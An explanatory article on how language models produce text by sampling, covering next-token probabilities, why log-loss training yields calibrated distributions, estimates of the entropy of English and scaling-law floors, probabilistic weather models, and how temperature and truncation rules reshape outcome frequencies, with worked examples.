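# Probabilistic simulation in language models

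## What happens when a language model generates one token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. To generate writing, a program draws one of those pieces at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, one piece at a time. Because every step involves a random draw, the same opening can lead to many different texts, some far more often than others. Someone who runs a model a thousand times from one opening gets a thousand versions of what might follow, and can count how often each ending occurs. Some researchers therefore describe language models as simulators.

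In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) credit Claude Shannon in 1948, and Miller and Selfridge in 1950, with the early proposals to generate text by sampling. The simplest models that do this predict each word from the previous word or few words. A large language model makes the same kind of prediction from thousands of words of preceding text.

Models that generate text from left to right, one token at a time, dominate current practice, according to *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a mathematical account of how these systems work. The paper also describes diffusion models, which work on a whole block of text at once. The steps of next-token generation do not apply to them.

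### Tokens and context

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, either a word or a part of a word, and the model's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. Baptista and colleagues give the example of the string abcababc, where the most frequent pair is ab. Replacing ab with d gives dcddc, and then replacing dc with e gives ede. For English, the procedure turns about a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The most common words become single tokens, while a rare word may take several, though textbook examples mostly treat every word as one token.

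The context is all the tokens the model receives as input when it predicts the next one. In a chatbot, it begins with the system prompt, a hidden text written by the company, followed by the conversation so far and any part of the current answer that already exists. Jurafsky and Martin note that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is 1,700 words long. Every model has a maximum context length, which was 4,096 tokens for one version of Meta's LLaMA-2. Recent models have a maximum of a million or more, according to Simmons (2025) in *Heads or Tails*, a paper on what it means for a language model to simulate a coin toss.

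### From context to probabilities

Take Jurafsky and Martin's example, the context "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network, in most current systems a design called the transformer, replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. The layers mix in numbers from earlier positions, so the list at the last position comes to depend on the whole context. That final list is the hidden state, $h$. One more multiplication turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026), with the step number left out,

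$$z = W_u h + b$$

where the matrix $W_u$ has one row for each token and $b$ adds a fixed offset to each score. These scores, or logits, can be any real numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called softmax converts them. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}$$

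For the four words, the calculation runs as follows.

| Next word | Score | $e$ to the power of the score | Probability | Share of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 0 to 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.92 to 1 |

The column of probabilities is the next-token distribution: one number for every possible next token, all of them together summing to one.

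Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.72 times as probable, regardless of the other tokens' scores. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which, after "The dog chased", "cat" scores 2.0 and "ball" scores 1.0. Their probabilities are 0.659 and 0.242, a ratio of 2.72.

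A power of $e$ can be tiny but never zero, so the formula also gives every token in the vocabulary some probability in every context. Baptista and colleagues point out that no hard constraint therefore prevents a model from stating that two times two is five, though it may be very unlikely to do so.

Every step so far is deterministic. The network's weights (the numbers set by training) don't change during generation, and the same context always produces the same scores and probabilities, apart from small rounding differences on real hardware. A distribution of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 is as definite an output as a single number. This fixed mapping from a context to a next-token distribution is the model's transition rule.

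### The draw

A list of probabilities is not yet text. Something has to pick one token from it, and the procedure that does so is the decoding rule. Simmons builds this into his definition of a language model, which has two parts: a conditional probability distribution over tokens, and a sampling function. The sampling function takes in a next-token distribution and a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and gives back a token. At step $i$,

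$$w_i = \text{Sample}\big(P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),\; r_i\big)$$

One simple way to build such a function is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, as in the last column of the table, and choose the word whose stretch contains $r$. If $r$ is 0.60, the next word is "the", and if $r$ is 0.95, it is "that". When every value of $r$ is equally likely, each word is chosen with exactly its assigned probability.

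The function is deterministic, so the same distribution and the same $r$ always give the same token. The randomness comes from $r$, which is produced outside the network, in practice by a pseudo-random number generator. This is an ordinary algorithm that starts from an initial number, the seed, and produces a sequence that looks random. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the function *torch.multinomial* takes a row of probabilities or weights, and optionally a pseudo-random number generator, and returns the positions it has drawn. In the documentation's example, the weights are 0, 10, 3 and 0, and four draws give the second entry three times and the third entry once.

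The context and the list of random numbers together determine the whole text. When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the difference normally comes from the random numbers, since the question, the weights and the transition rule were the same both times.

Simmons uses a coin to show why the definition needs both of its parts. Suppose that after the prompt "flip a coin" a model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. Sampling between these two tokens produces a nearly fair coin. Always choosing the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, produces "Heads" every time. The network is the same in both cases, so a claim about how often a language model does something is incomplete without the decoding rule. Jurafsky and Martin write that the most common choice for large models is some form of random sampling, usually with an adjustment such as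 temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw.

Suppose the program draws "the". It adds the word to the context, which now reads "So long and thanks for the", and the network computes a new distribution, either from scratch or using stored intermediate results. The network treats the drawn word in the same way as the words before it. The transition rule takes only the tokens as input, so the network receives no separate record that "the" had a probability of 0.33 or that "all" was the most likely word. Under plain left-to-right sampling, no later step changes the drawn word.

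The loop ends when the draw produces a special token that marks the end of the text, or when the text reaches a maximum length. The end token, like any other token, has a probability at each step, so the length of an answer is partly random. A complete text produced by this loop is called a rollout.

### The probability of a whole text

The probability of a complete text follows from the single steps by the chain rule of probability. For a text of $m$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$,

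$$P(t_1, \dots, t_m) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

The probability of a sequence of tokens is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. If there is a prompt, it stays fixed, and the product includes only the probabilities of the new tokens. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The probability of the answer "Charles Darwin" is the probability of "Charles" given the question, times the probability of "Darwin" given the question and "Charles". If these were 0.9 and 0.98, the answer would have a probability of about 0.88.

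The chain rule holds exactly for any distribution over sequences, without assuming that words are independent. So, as Baptista and colleagues note, drawing one token at a time gives an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. A program that samples from the model's unmodified probabilities produces complete stories with exactly the frequencies the model implies, even though it never looks more than one token ahead.

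Any particular long text is very improbable. If each of a hundred tokens has a probability of one half, the whole text has a probability of about one in $10^{30}$. It is usually more useful to know the probability that a text belongs to some group, such as all the answers that name Darwin or all the stories with a happy ending.

### A story with three openings

A small invented example makes this concrete. A story begins "The visitor turned out to be a", and the next-token distribution is

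- doctor, 0.5
- spy, 0.3
- ghost, 0.2

The story then continues for some paragraphs and either ends in an arrest or does not. After "doctor" it does so with probability 0.1, after "spy" with probability 0.7, and after "ghost" with probability 0. There are three paths to an arrest. The chain rule gives the probability of each, and since a story can take only one of them, the three add up:

$$P(\text{arrest}) = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.05 + 0.21 + 0 = 0.26$$

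Of a thousand stories generated from this opening, we should expect about 260 to end in an arrest, some 210 of them about a spy and 50 about a doctor. The opening's outcome distribution, which is how often rollouts from it end in each result, is 0.26 for an arrest and 0.74 for no arrest.

At each step the network outputs probabilities only for the next token, whereas an arrest at the end of a story is a property of the whole text. The network therefore never outputs the 0.26, which exists only as a sum over paths. The 0.1 and the 0.7 are also sums, each over a huge number of continuations that describe an arrest in different words. In a real model, the zero for the ghost would be a very small positive number, since softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, and the three words would share the distribution with the rest of the vocabulary.

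With three words, the sum fits on one line. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a story of 100 tokens, there are $10^{400}$ possible texts, too many for any computer to go through. In practice, people estimate an outcome distribution by generating rollouts and counting how often each outcome occurs.

### Base models, post-training and simulators

A language model is first trained only to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a problem solver, for example by training it on instructions paired with good responses, or by reinforcement learning on people's preferences between responses. This changes the model's weights and therefore its probabilities, but the model still generates each token by computing scores from the context and using them to draw a token at random.

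Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use "simulator" to mean the combination of a base model, token-by-token sampling and a suitable user interface. The core of the idea is that a decoding rule runs a transition rule forward, and this description can also be tried on post-trained models. A simulacrum is a character or process that appears in the resulting text, such as the spy in the story. They stress that simulacra come into being only when the simulator runs. Before the token is sampled, "spy" has a probability of 0.3, but the spy does not yet exist.

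The story of the visitor gave probabilities without explaining them. Why should training on texts that each contain one definite next word lead to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of one answer? What happens to the 0.26 under a different decoding rule, and does a fixed seed or greedy decoding remove the randomness? One word moved the chance of an arrest from 0.1 to 0.7. How common are such turning points in real rollouts, and is there any fact about who the visitor is before the model generates that word? The model's 26 per cent may or may not match how often such stories, or such visits, end in an arrest, and a thousand rollouts may not be enough to tell. The answers determine how far we can justify calling the model a simulator.

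## Why training produces probabilities instead of one answer

Each position in a training text has exactly one next token, the one its author wrote. The probabilities come from the way developers score a model's predictions during training. At every position the network outputs a next-token distribution $q$, and the training program computes a cost from the probability that $q$ gave to the token that actually comes next:

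$$\text{log loss} = -\ln q(\text{actual next token})$$

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. As the probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss.

### The cheapest prediction

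Suppose a large text collection contains many sentences that begin "After lunch she ordered a cup of". The next word is "tea" in 70 per cent of them and "coffee" in 30 per cent, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which word will follow, so the model has to give the same distribution every time. Its average loss depends on the probability it gives to "tea".

| Probability given to "tea" | Cost when "tea" comes next | Cost when "coffee" comes next | Average cost in nats |
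|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Suppose the next word is "tea" in seven cases out of ten and "coffee" in the other three. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.99 has almost no loss when "tea" appears, but its loss on "coffee" is so large that its average loss is more than double that of a model that gives "tea" 0.7. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 1 has infinite loss when "coffee" appears.

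The cheapest prediction matches the true frequencies, and this holds for any number of possible tokens. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token in a given context. The expected log loss of a model that predicts $q$ splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy of } p} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence of } q \text{ from } p}$$

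The right-hand side is the left-hand side with $\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)$ subtracted and added back. The entropy measures how spread out the true distribution is. It doesn't contain $q$, so no change to the model can lower it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. To see this, use the fact that $\ln u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$:

$$-\text{divergence} = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x q(x) - \sum_x p(x) \;\le\; 0$$

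The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ everywhere. The best prediction is therefore the true conditional distribution, and its expected loss is the entropy, which is 0.61 nats in the example. Predicting 0.5 adds 0.08 nats to that loss, and predicting 0.99 adds 0.78.

Training reaches this point through many small corrections. With softmax, one training step on a sentence raises the score of the word that came next in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to that word's probability. In ten typical sentences, seven continue with "tea" and three with "coffee". If the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.7, the seven tea sentences raise its score by 0.3 each and the three coffee sentences lower it by 0.7 each. Both total 2.1, so the score doesn't change. If the model gives "tea" 0.9, the increases total 0.7 and the decreases total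 2.7, so the score falls.

The result extends to whole texts. By the chain rule, the log losses at successive positions add up to $-\ln P(\text{text})$, the log loss for the complete text. If a model minimised its expected loss at every position, plain sampling would therefore produce whole texts with the same frequencies as the process that generated the training data. Some researchers use this argument to justify calling language models simulators.

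The theorem is about expected loss over unlimited text, but a real training set is finite, and most long contexts occur in it only once. For a context that occurs once, training loss is lowest when the network gives probability 1 to the word that followed, which is memorisation. The network gives a probability like 0.7 instead because it uses the same weights for billions of contexts and can't treat each one separately, so it pools the lunch sentences with others that resemble them. How well the pooled frequencies fit a new context has to be tested.

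### Proper scoring rules

Log loss belongs to a family of formulas that statisticians developed to judge forecasters. A scoring rule takes a stated distribution and the outcome that occurred, and gives a number, here a cost. Let $s(q, p)$ be the average cost of stating $q$ when outcomes really come from $p$. In the standard definition, which *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) sets out, the rule is proper if

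$$s(q, p) \ge s(p, p) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. Under a proper rule a forecaster can't do better on average than by stating the true probabilities. Under a strictly proper rule, every other statement does worse.

Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the tea example it averages 0.21 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.29 for 0.99 and 0.30 for certainty. The minimum is at the same prediction as with log loss, but the penalty for overconfidence is far smaller. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) shows that each proper rule has its own entropy and divergence, so the split into an unavoidable part and an avoidable part applies to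 other proper rules as well as log loss. Minimising the expected score under any strictly proper rule leads to the true distribution, although *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) adds that some rules may get there less efficiently than others with finite samples.

Log loss ignores how the model divided probability among the events that did not happen, as *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) points out. If "tea" comes next and had a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36 whether the remaining 0.3 went to "coffee" or to "gravel". Favouring "gravel" over "coffee" increases the loss only in sentences where "coffee" comes next.

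Some simple scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a model's score were the probability it gave to the actual next word. If it gave "tea" a probability of $q$, its average score would be $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Training the model to maximize this score on the same sentences would make it certain of "tea".

### Counting correct guesses

A more familiar measure is accuracy, the share of guesses that are right. Someone who always guesses "tea" is right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who randomly guesses "tea" seven times in ten and "coffee" otherwise is right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ per cent of the time. So a system scored only on accuracy should always give the most common answer. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.51 also gets the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.99, since "tea" is the top choice of both.

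The derivation applies only to base models. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning that rewards a complete answer for being correct, and such a reward doesn't favour a 70–30 split between answers. After this kind of training, there is no general reason to expect a model's probabilities to match frequencies in text.

### Squared error and the average that never occurs

For continuous quantities such as temperature, the usual objective is squared error. If $Y$ is the quantity and $g$ the forecast, the expected error is

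$$E\big[(Y-g)^2\big] = \text{variance of } Y + (g - \text{mean of } Y)^2$$

so the best single forecast is the mean. Suppose a cold front will arrive either before noon, which makes the noon temperature 5 degrees, or after noon, which makes it 15, with equal chances. The best forecast under squared error is 10 degrees, a temperature that will not occur.

The Brier score also uses squared error, but this causes no problem because the average of a list of ones and zeros is the share of ones, which is a probability. Averaging a list of temperatures gives only another temperature, which doesn't show that there were two possibilities.

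Developers of machine-learned weather models ran into this problem. Many of the early models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, learned from decades of weather records by minimising squared error, and each gave one forecast for each starting point. The forecast maps were blurred, especially for days further ahead. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, describes a model that draws random samples instead. It takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, draws a possible state for 12 hours later, adds it to the sequence and repeats, 30 times for a 15-day forecast. Repeating the whole process with new random numbers gives a different forecast, and a set of these forecasts is called an ensemble. Language models generate text by the same procedure, with text in place of weather states.

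Price and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. Single GenCast samples were sharp both one day and 15 days ahead, but the average of 50 samples was blurry, much like GraphCast's forecast. The sampled storm tracks varied widely a week before landfall and less as it approached. Averaging also distorted wind speeds. If a wind of 10 metres a second is equally likely to blow from the west or the east, its average velocity is zero, although the air moves at 10 metres a second either way. Accordingly, the team found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low, while GenCast's had almost no bias. GenCast also scored better than ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 measures.

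A newer system trains on a strictly proper rule directly. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe FGN, which learns by minimising the continuous ranked probability score. For each training case the program draws two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and compares them with the observed value $y$:

$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y|\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|$$

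The weather model FGN is trained to minimize a loss with two parts. The first part falls as the model's two forecasts get closer to the observation, and the second lowers the loss when the forecasts differ from each other. Without the second part, the model would do best by giving one middle value every time. On 2023 weather, FGN scored better than GenCast on 99.9 per cent of the targets, by 6.5 per cent on average, though the same company made both systems and the test.

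FGN's training loss is calculated separately for each location, unlike a language model's. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for each place could minimise this loss and still miss that neighbouring places tend to be wet together. FGN did well on tests of such regional patterns, which the team attributes to its design. A language model's training loss measures how well it predicts whole sequences, because each next-token distribution depends on the preceding tokens, and the log losses add up to the log loss of the whole text.

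### Three causes of spread

A next-token distribution can be spread out for quite different reasons.

One reason training produces probabilities is that some events in the world are random. In truthful reports of real coin tosses, "heads" follows the words "the coin landed on" about half the time, and no description of the scene before the toss would let a reader predict the result.

Another reason is that the context leaves out facts. After "Hello, my name is", a model has to divide its probability over many names. The writer knew her name, so the next word wasn't random to her, but the name isn't in the model's input. A text's hidden source is the unobserved writer, fact or situation that would have produced it. Much of the uncertainty in text is of this kind, since writers usually know what they are about to report.

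The last cause is the model's own limits. The context "17 × 24 =" contains everything needed to determine the answer, 408. If a model gives 408 a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among other numbers, the spread comes from weights that don't compute the product reliably. (The perfect predictor would still give wrong answers a little probability, because people sometimes write down wrong sums.)

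In the derivation, chance and missing facts contribute to the entropy of $p$, while the model's limits contribute to the divergence. But the network outputs only $q$, so a probability of 0.5 looks the same whether it comes from chance ("heads"), a missing fact ("Anna") or the model's limits ("408"). Log loss also favours the same behaviour in all three cases. A model that can't compute a product does best by giving each candidate answer a probability equal to how often it is right among cases the model can't tell apart, just as it does for coins.

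Separating the causes requires changing something and observing the effect. Adding the writer's name to the context collapses the spread over names, and a better model or more steps of working collapses the spread over products, but none of these changes affects the spread over coin flips. FGN roughly separates two kinds of uncertainty by design. Alet and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and imperfect learning, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness that remains for the model. They trained four copies of the network from different random starting points. Disagreement among the copies represents the epistemic part, and random numbers fed into each copy produce the aleatoric part. The separation is only approximate because networks with the same design and training data may agree on the same mistake.

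Their aleatoric part also mixes chance with missing facts, because it includes details of the atmosphere that the input data don't capture but better instruments could measure. Whether an uncertainty is chance or ignorance depends partly on what data the predictor receives.

### How much uncertainty remains

In 1951, Claude Shannon tried to measure the entropy of text, which is the lower limit on any model's loss, by using people as the predictors. He showed a person part of a passage and had them guess the next letter until they got it right. Fewer guesses indicate less uncertainty, so Shannon could derive upper and lower bounds on the entropy from the number of guesses. With 100 letters of preceding text, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, according to *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009). If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the entropy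 would be 4.75 bits.

The same paper lists later estimates. Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter instead of only guessing it, and found between 1.25 and 1.35 bits. A data-compression method gave 1.46, and one that searches for repeated strings gave 1.77 on a million characters by one author. An imperfect compressor uses extra bits equal to its divergence, so its figure is only an upper bound on the entropy. The higher figures therefore need not mean that English is less predictable than Shannon thought. The samples also differ, and *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) doubts that any of them represented English as a whole.

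Scaling laws offer another route. These are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes, so that they can extend the curve to models nobody has trained. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and used the form

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. As both grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and only $E$ remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reading, that $E$ is the irreducible loss and corresponds to the entropy of natural text.

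Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed data for 240 of the training runs from a published chart, repeated the fit and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They traced much of the disagreement to the original fitting program, which had stopped before it reached the best values. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed the fault.

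The constant $E$ is a large part of the predicted loss under either estimate. For Chinchilla, the model with 70 billion weights that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their results, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.92, and $E$ makes up 88 per cent of it. The corrected formula predicts 1.97, and $E$ makes up 92 per cent. At four or five characters per token, both estimates of $E$ come to about 0.5 to 0.7 bits per character, which is close to Shannon's lower bound. The comparison is loose because the texts, alphabets and context lengths differ.

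There are good reasons not to treat $E$ as a measured constant of language. It is the value that an assumed curve approaches, and other formulas for the curve exist. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several. Even with the standard formula, the data may not determine $E$, because a low floor with a slow decline can match the observed losses about as well as a high floor with a fast decline. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs and found that fits at least as good as the standard procedure's can disagree widely about larger models. The amounts of computation these fits implied for a given target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that range came from poor optimisation, but the factor was still about 75 on artificial data, where Mlodozeniec and Frei could prove that two fits were within 1 per cent of the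 best possible.

A further difficulty is that the lowest possible loss depends on the length of the context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) replayed Shannon's game with four language models in place of people. They gave the models tens of thousands of passages from web pages and recorded the log loss, an upper bound on the entropy, at each distance from the start. With 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's bounds. The loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, whereas Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at about 100. The loss on poetry was higher and did seem to level off.

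The remaining entropy is therefore irreducible only for a given kind of text and length of context. More context supplies some of the missing facts, such as the subject, the names and the writer's habits. Scheibner and colleagues note that their curves are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls to zero in very long texts, but 10,000 characters are far too few to show it.

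The researchers also compared each model's average log loss with the average entropy of its distributions, which is the log loss we would expect if those distributions were correct. In long contexts, the two nearly agreed for three of the models. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the entropy was lower than the log loss, which means its predictions were overconfident on average. The two would agree if the models were close to the true distribution, but as the researchers say, there are other explanations. A model that always gave each token its overall frequency in the language, regardless of context, would pass the same test while predicting very badly.

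An average also doesn't show how much the uncertainty varies from one position to the next. Schürmann and Grassberger (2007), in *The predictability of letters in written english*, found that a letter deep inside a word has four to five times less entropy than the first letter. In the passages Scheibner and colleagues used, a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable as the context lengthened. At many positions one token has nearly all the probability, but at others, such as after "a cup of", several tokens are plausible.

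## How decoding rules reshape the possible outcomes

Under plain sampling, the program draws each token from the model's unmodified probabilities, and the story about the visitor ends in an arrest 26 per cent of the time. Much of the software that runs language models changes those probabilities before the draw, which can make an ending more common, rarer or impossible.

To keep the arithmetic short, we can treat everything after the story's first word as one more draw with two possible results, an arrest or no arrest.

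### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_T(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}/T}}$$

This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and then dividing by the new total so that the probabilities again sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before the division. For the story's first word, squaring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These total 0.38, so the new probabilities are 0.658 for "doctor", 0.237 for "spy" and 0.105 for "ghost".

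The same thing happens at the second draw. After "doctor", the probability of an arrest falls from 0.1 to $0.01/0.82 = 0.012$. After "spy", it rises from 0.7 to $0.49/0.58 = 0.845$. Altogether,

$$P(\text{arrest}) = 0.658 \times 0.012 + 0.237 \times 0.845 + 0.105 \times 0 \approx 0.21$$

Arrests have become rarer overall, even though a spy is now more likely to be arrested. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution by taking square roots of the probabilities, which makes the probability of an arrest about 0.30.

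As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 1, and the rule becomes greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks "doctor" and then no arrest in every story. Someone who saw only its output would think this opening never leads to an arrest.

### Cutting off the tail

Any temperature above zero leaves every token with some probability, including thousands that make no sense in the context. For this reason, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers almost always combine temperature with truncation. A truncation rule keeps a set $K$ of tokens, deletes the others, and renormalises before the draw:

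$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in K} P(u)} \text{ for } v \text{ in } K, \qquad P'(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The common rules differ in how they choose $K$:

- top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens
- top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total reaches $p$
- min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's, $P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times P_{\max}$

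Under top-p with $p = 0.75$, "doctor" and "spy" have a combined probability of 0.8, which exceeds the threshold, so the rule deletes "ghost" and rescales the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. After "doctor", the ending without an arrest has probability 0.9, so the rule deletes the arrest. After "spy", neither ending reaches 0.75 alone, so both remain. The probability of an arrest is therefore $0.375 \times 0.7 = 0.2625$.

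| Decoding rule | Doctor stories in 1,000 | Spy stories | Ghost stories | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 500 | 300 | 200 | 260 |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 658 | 237 | 105 | 208 |
| Temperature 2 | 415 | 322 | 263 | 298 |
| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 625 | 375 | 0 | 325 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.75$ | 625 | 375 | 0 | 263 |
| Min-p, $p_{\text{base}} = 0.5$ | 625 | 375 | 0 | 375 |

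Top-p barely changes the number of arrests, but it removes every ghost story and every story in which a doctor is arrested. The model gives the word "ghost" a probability of 0.2, yet a million rollouts under this rule would not contain a single ghost. An unchanged frequency for one outcome therefore doesn't show that a decoding rule has left the distribution unchanged.

The truncation settings in the table are stricter than usual because the example has so few options. Top-p is usually set between 0.9 and 0.95. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, recommends a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.05 to 0.1. Values in that range would remove none of this story's options.

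With real vocabularies, the rules differ mainly in how they respond to the shape of the distribution. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whether the next word is nearly certain or very uncertain. Top-p keeps few tokens in the first case and many in the second, but it becomes less selective when a high temperature has flattened the distribution. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the next word completes a statement that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The word "light" has a probability of 98.3 per cent at temperature 1 and 34.4 per cent at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p includes many poor candidates to reach its required total, and the probability of "light" rises only to 38.2 per cent. Min-p with a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.1 sets the threshold at 3.44 per cent, which leaves only "light" and "sunlight", with probabilities of 80.9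 and 19.1 per cent.

The order of the operations also matters, so two programs with identical settings can sample from different distributions. If min-p came before temperature in this example, its threshold would be 9.83 per cent, only "light" would pass, and no temperature could change the result. La Rosa (2026) points out in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first by default.

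Min-p sets its threshold from the top token's probability alone and ignores how the rest is distributed, a weakness that *Top-H Decoding* (2025) describes. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each. With a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.1, the threshold is 0.04, so min-p excludes the sixty others, which together hold 60 per cent of the probability, and always picks the top token.

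### Sharpening whole texts

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step. It would be easy to assume that this is the same as squaring the probability of each whole text, but the results differ. The story has five possible paths:

| Path | Probability | Square | Share after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, arrest | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.008 |
| Doctor, no arrest | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.681 |
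| Spy, arrest | 0.21 | 0.0441 | 0.148 |
| Spy, no arrest | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.027 |
| Ghost, no arrest | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.135 |

The two paths with an arrest now have a total probability of about 0.16, compared with 0.21 under temperature 0.5. Spy stories make up 18 per cent of the total instead of 24, and ghost stories 13 per cent instead of 11. This is because squaring reduces the total probability more when it is split among several continuations. The only ending after "ghost" has probability 1, which squaring leaves unchanged. The endings after "spy" have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, whose squares add up to only 0.58. Per-token temperature renormalises the probabilities for the second draw so that they add up to 1, so this loss never affects the choice of the first word.

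In general, if $\alpha$ is the power, the weights for a next token $v$ are

$$\text{whole-text sharpening: } \sum_{\text{texts with } v} P(\text{text})^{\alpha} \qquad \text{temperature } 1/\alpha\text{: } \Big(\sum_{\text{texts with } v} P(\text{text})\Big)^{\alpha}$$

where both sums run over all the texts that begin with the current context followed by $v$. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) cites a result by Ji and colleagues that connects the two: whole-text sharpening equals low-temperature sampling with each token's weight multiplied by a factor for the quality of its futures. In the story, those factors are 0.82 for "doctor", 0.58 for "spy" and 1 for "ghost".

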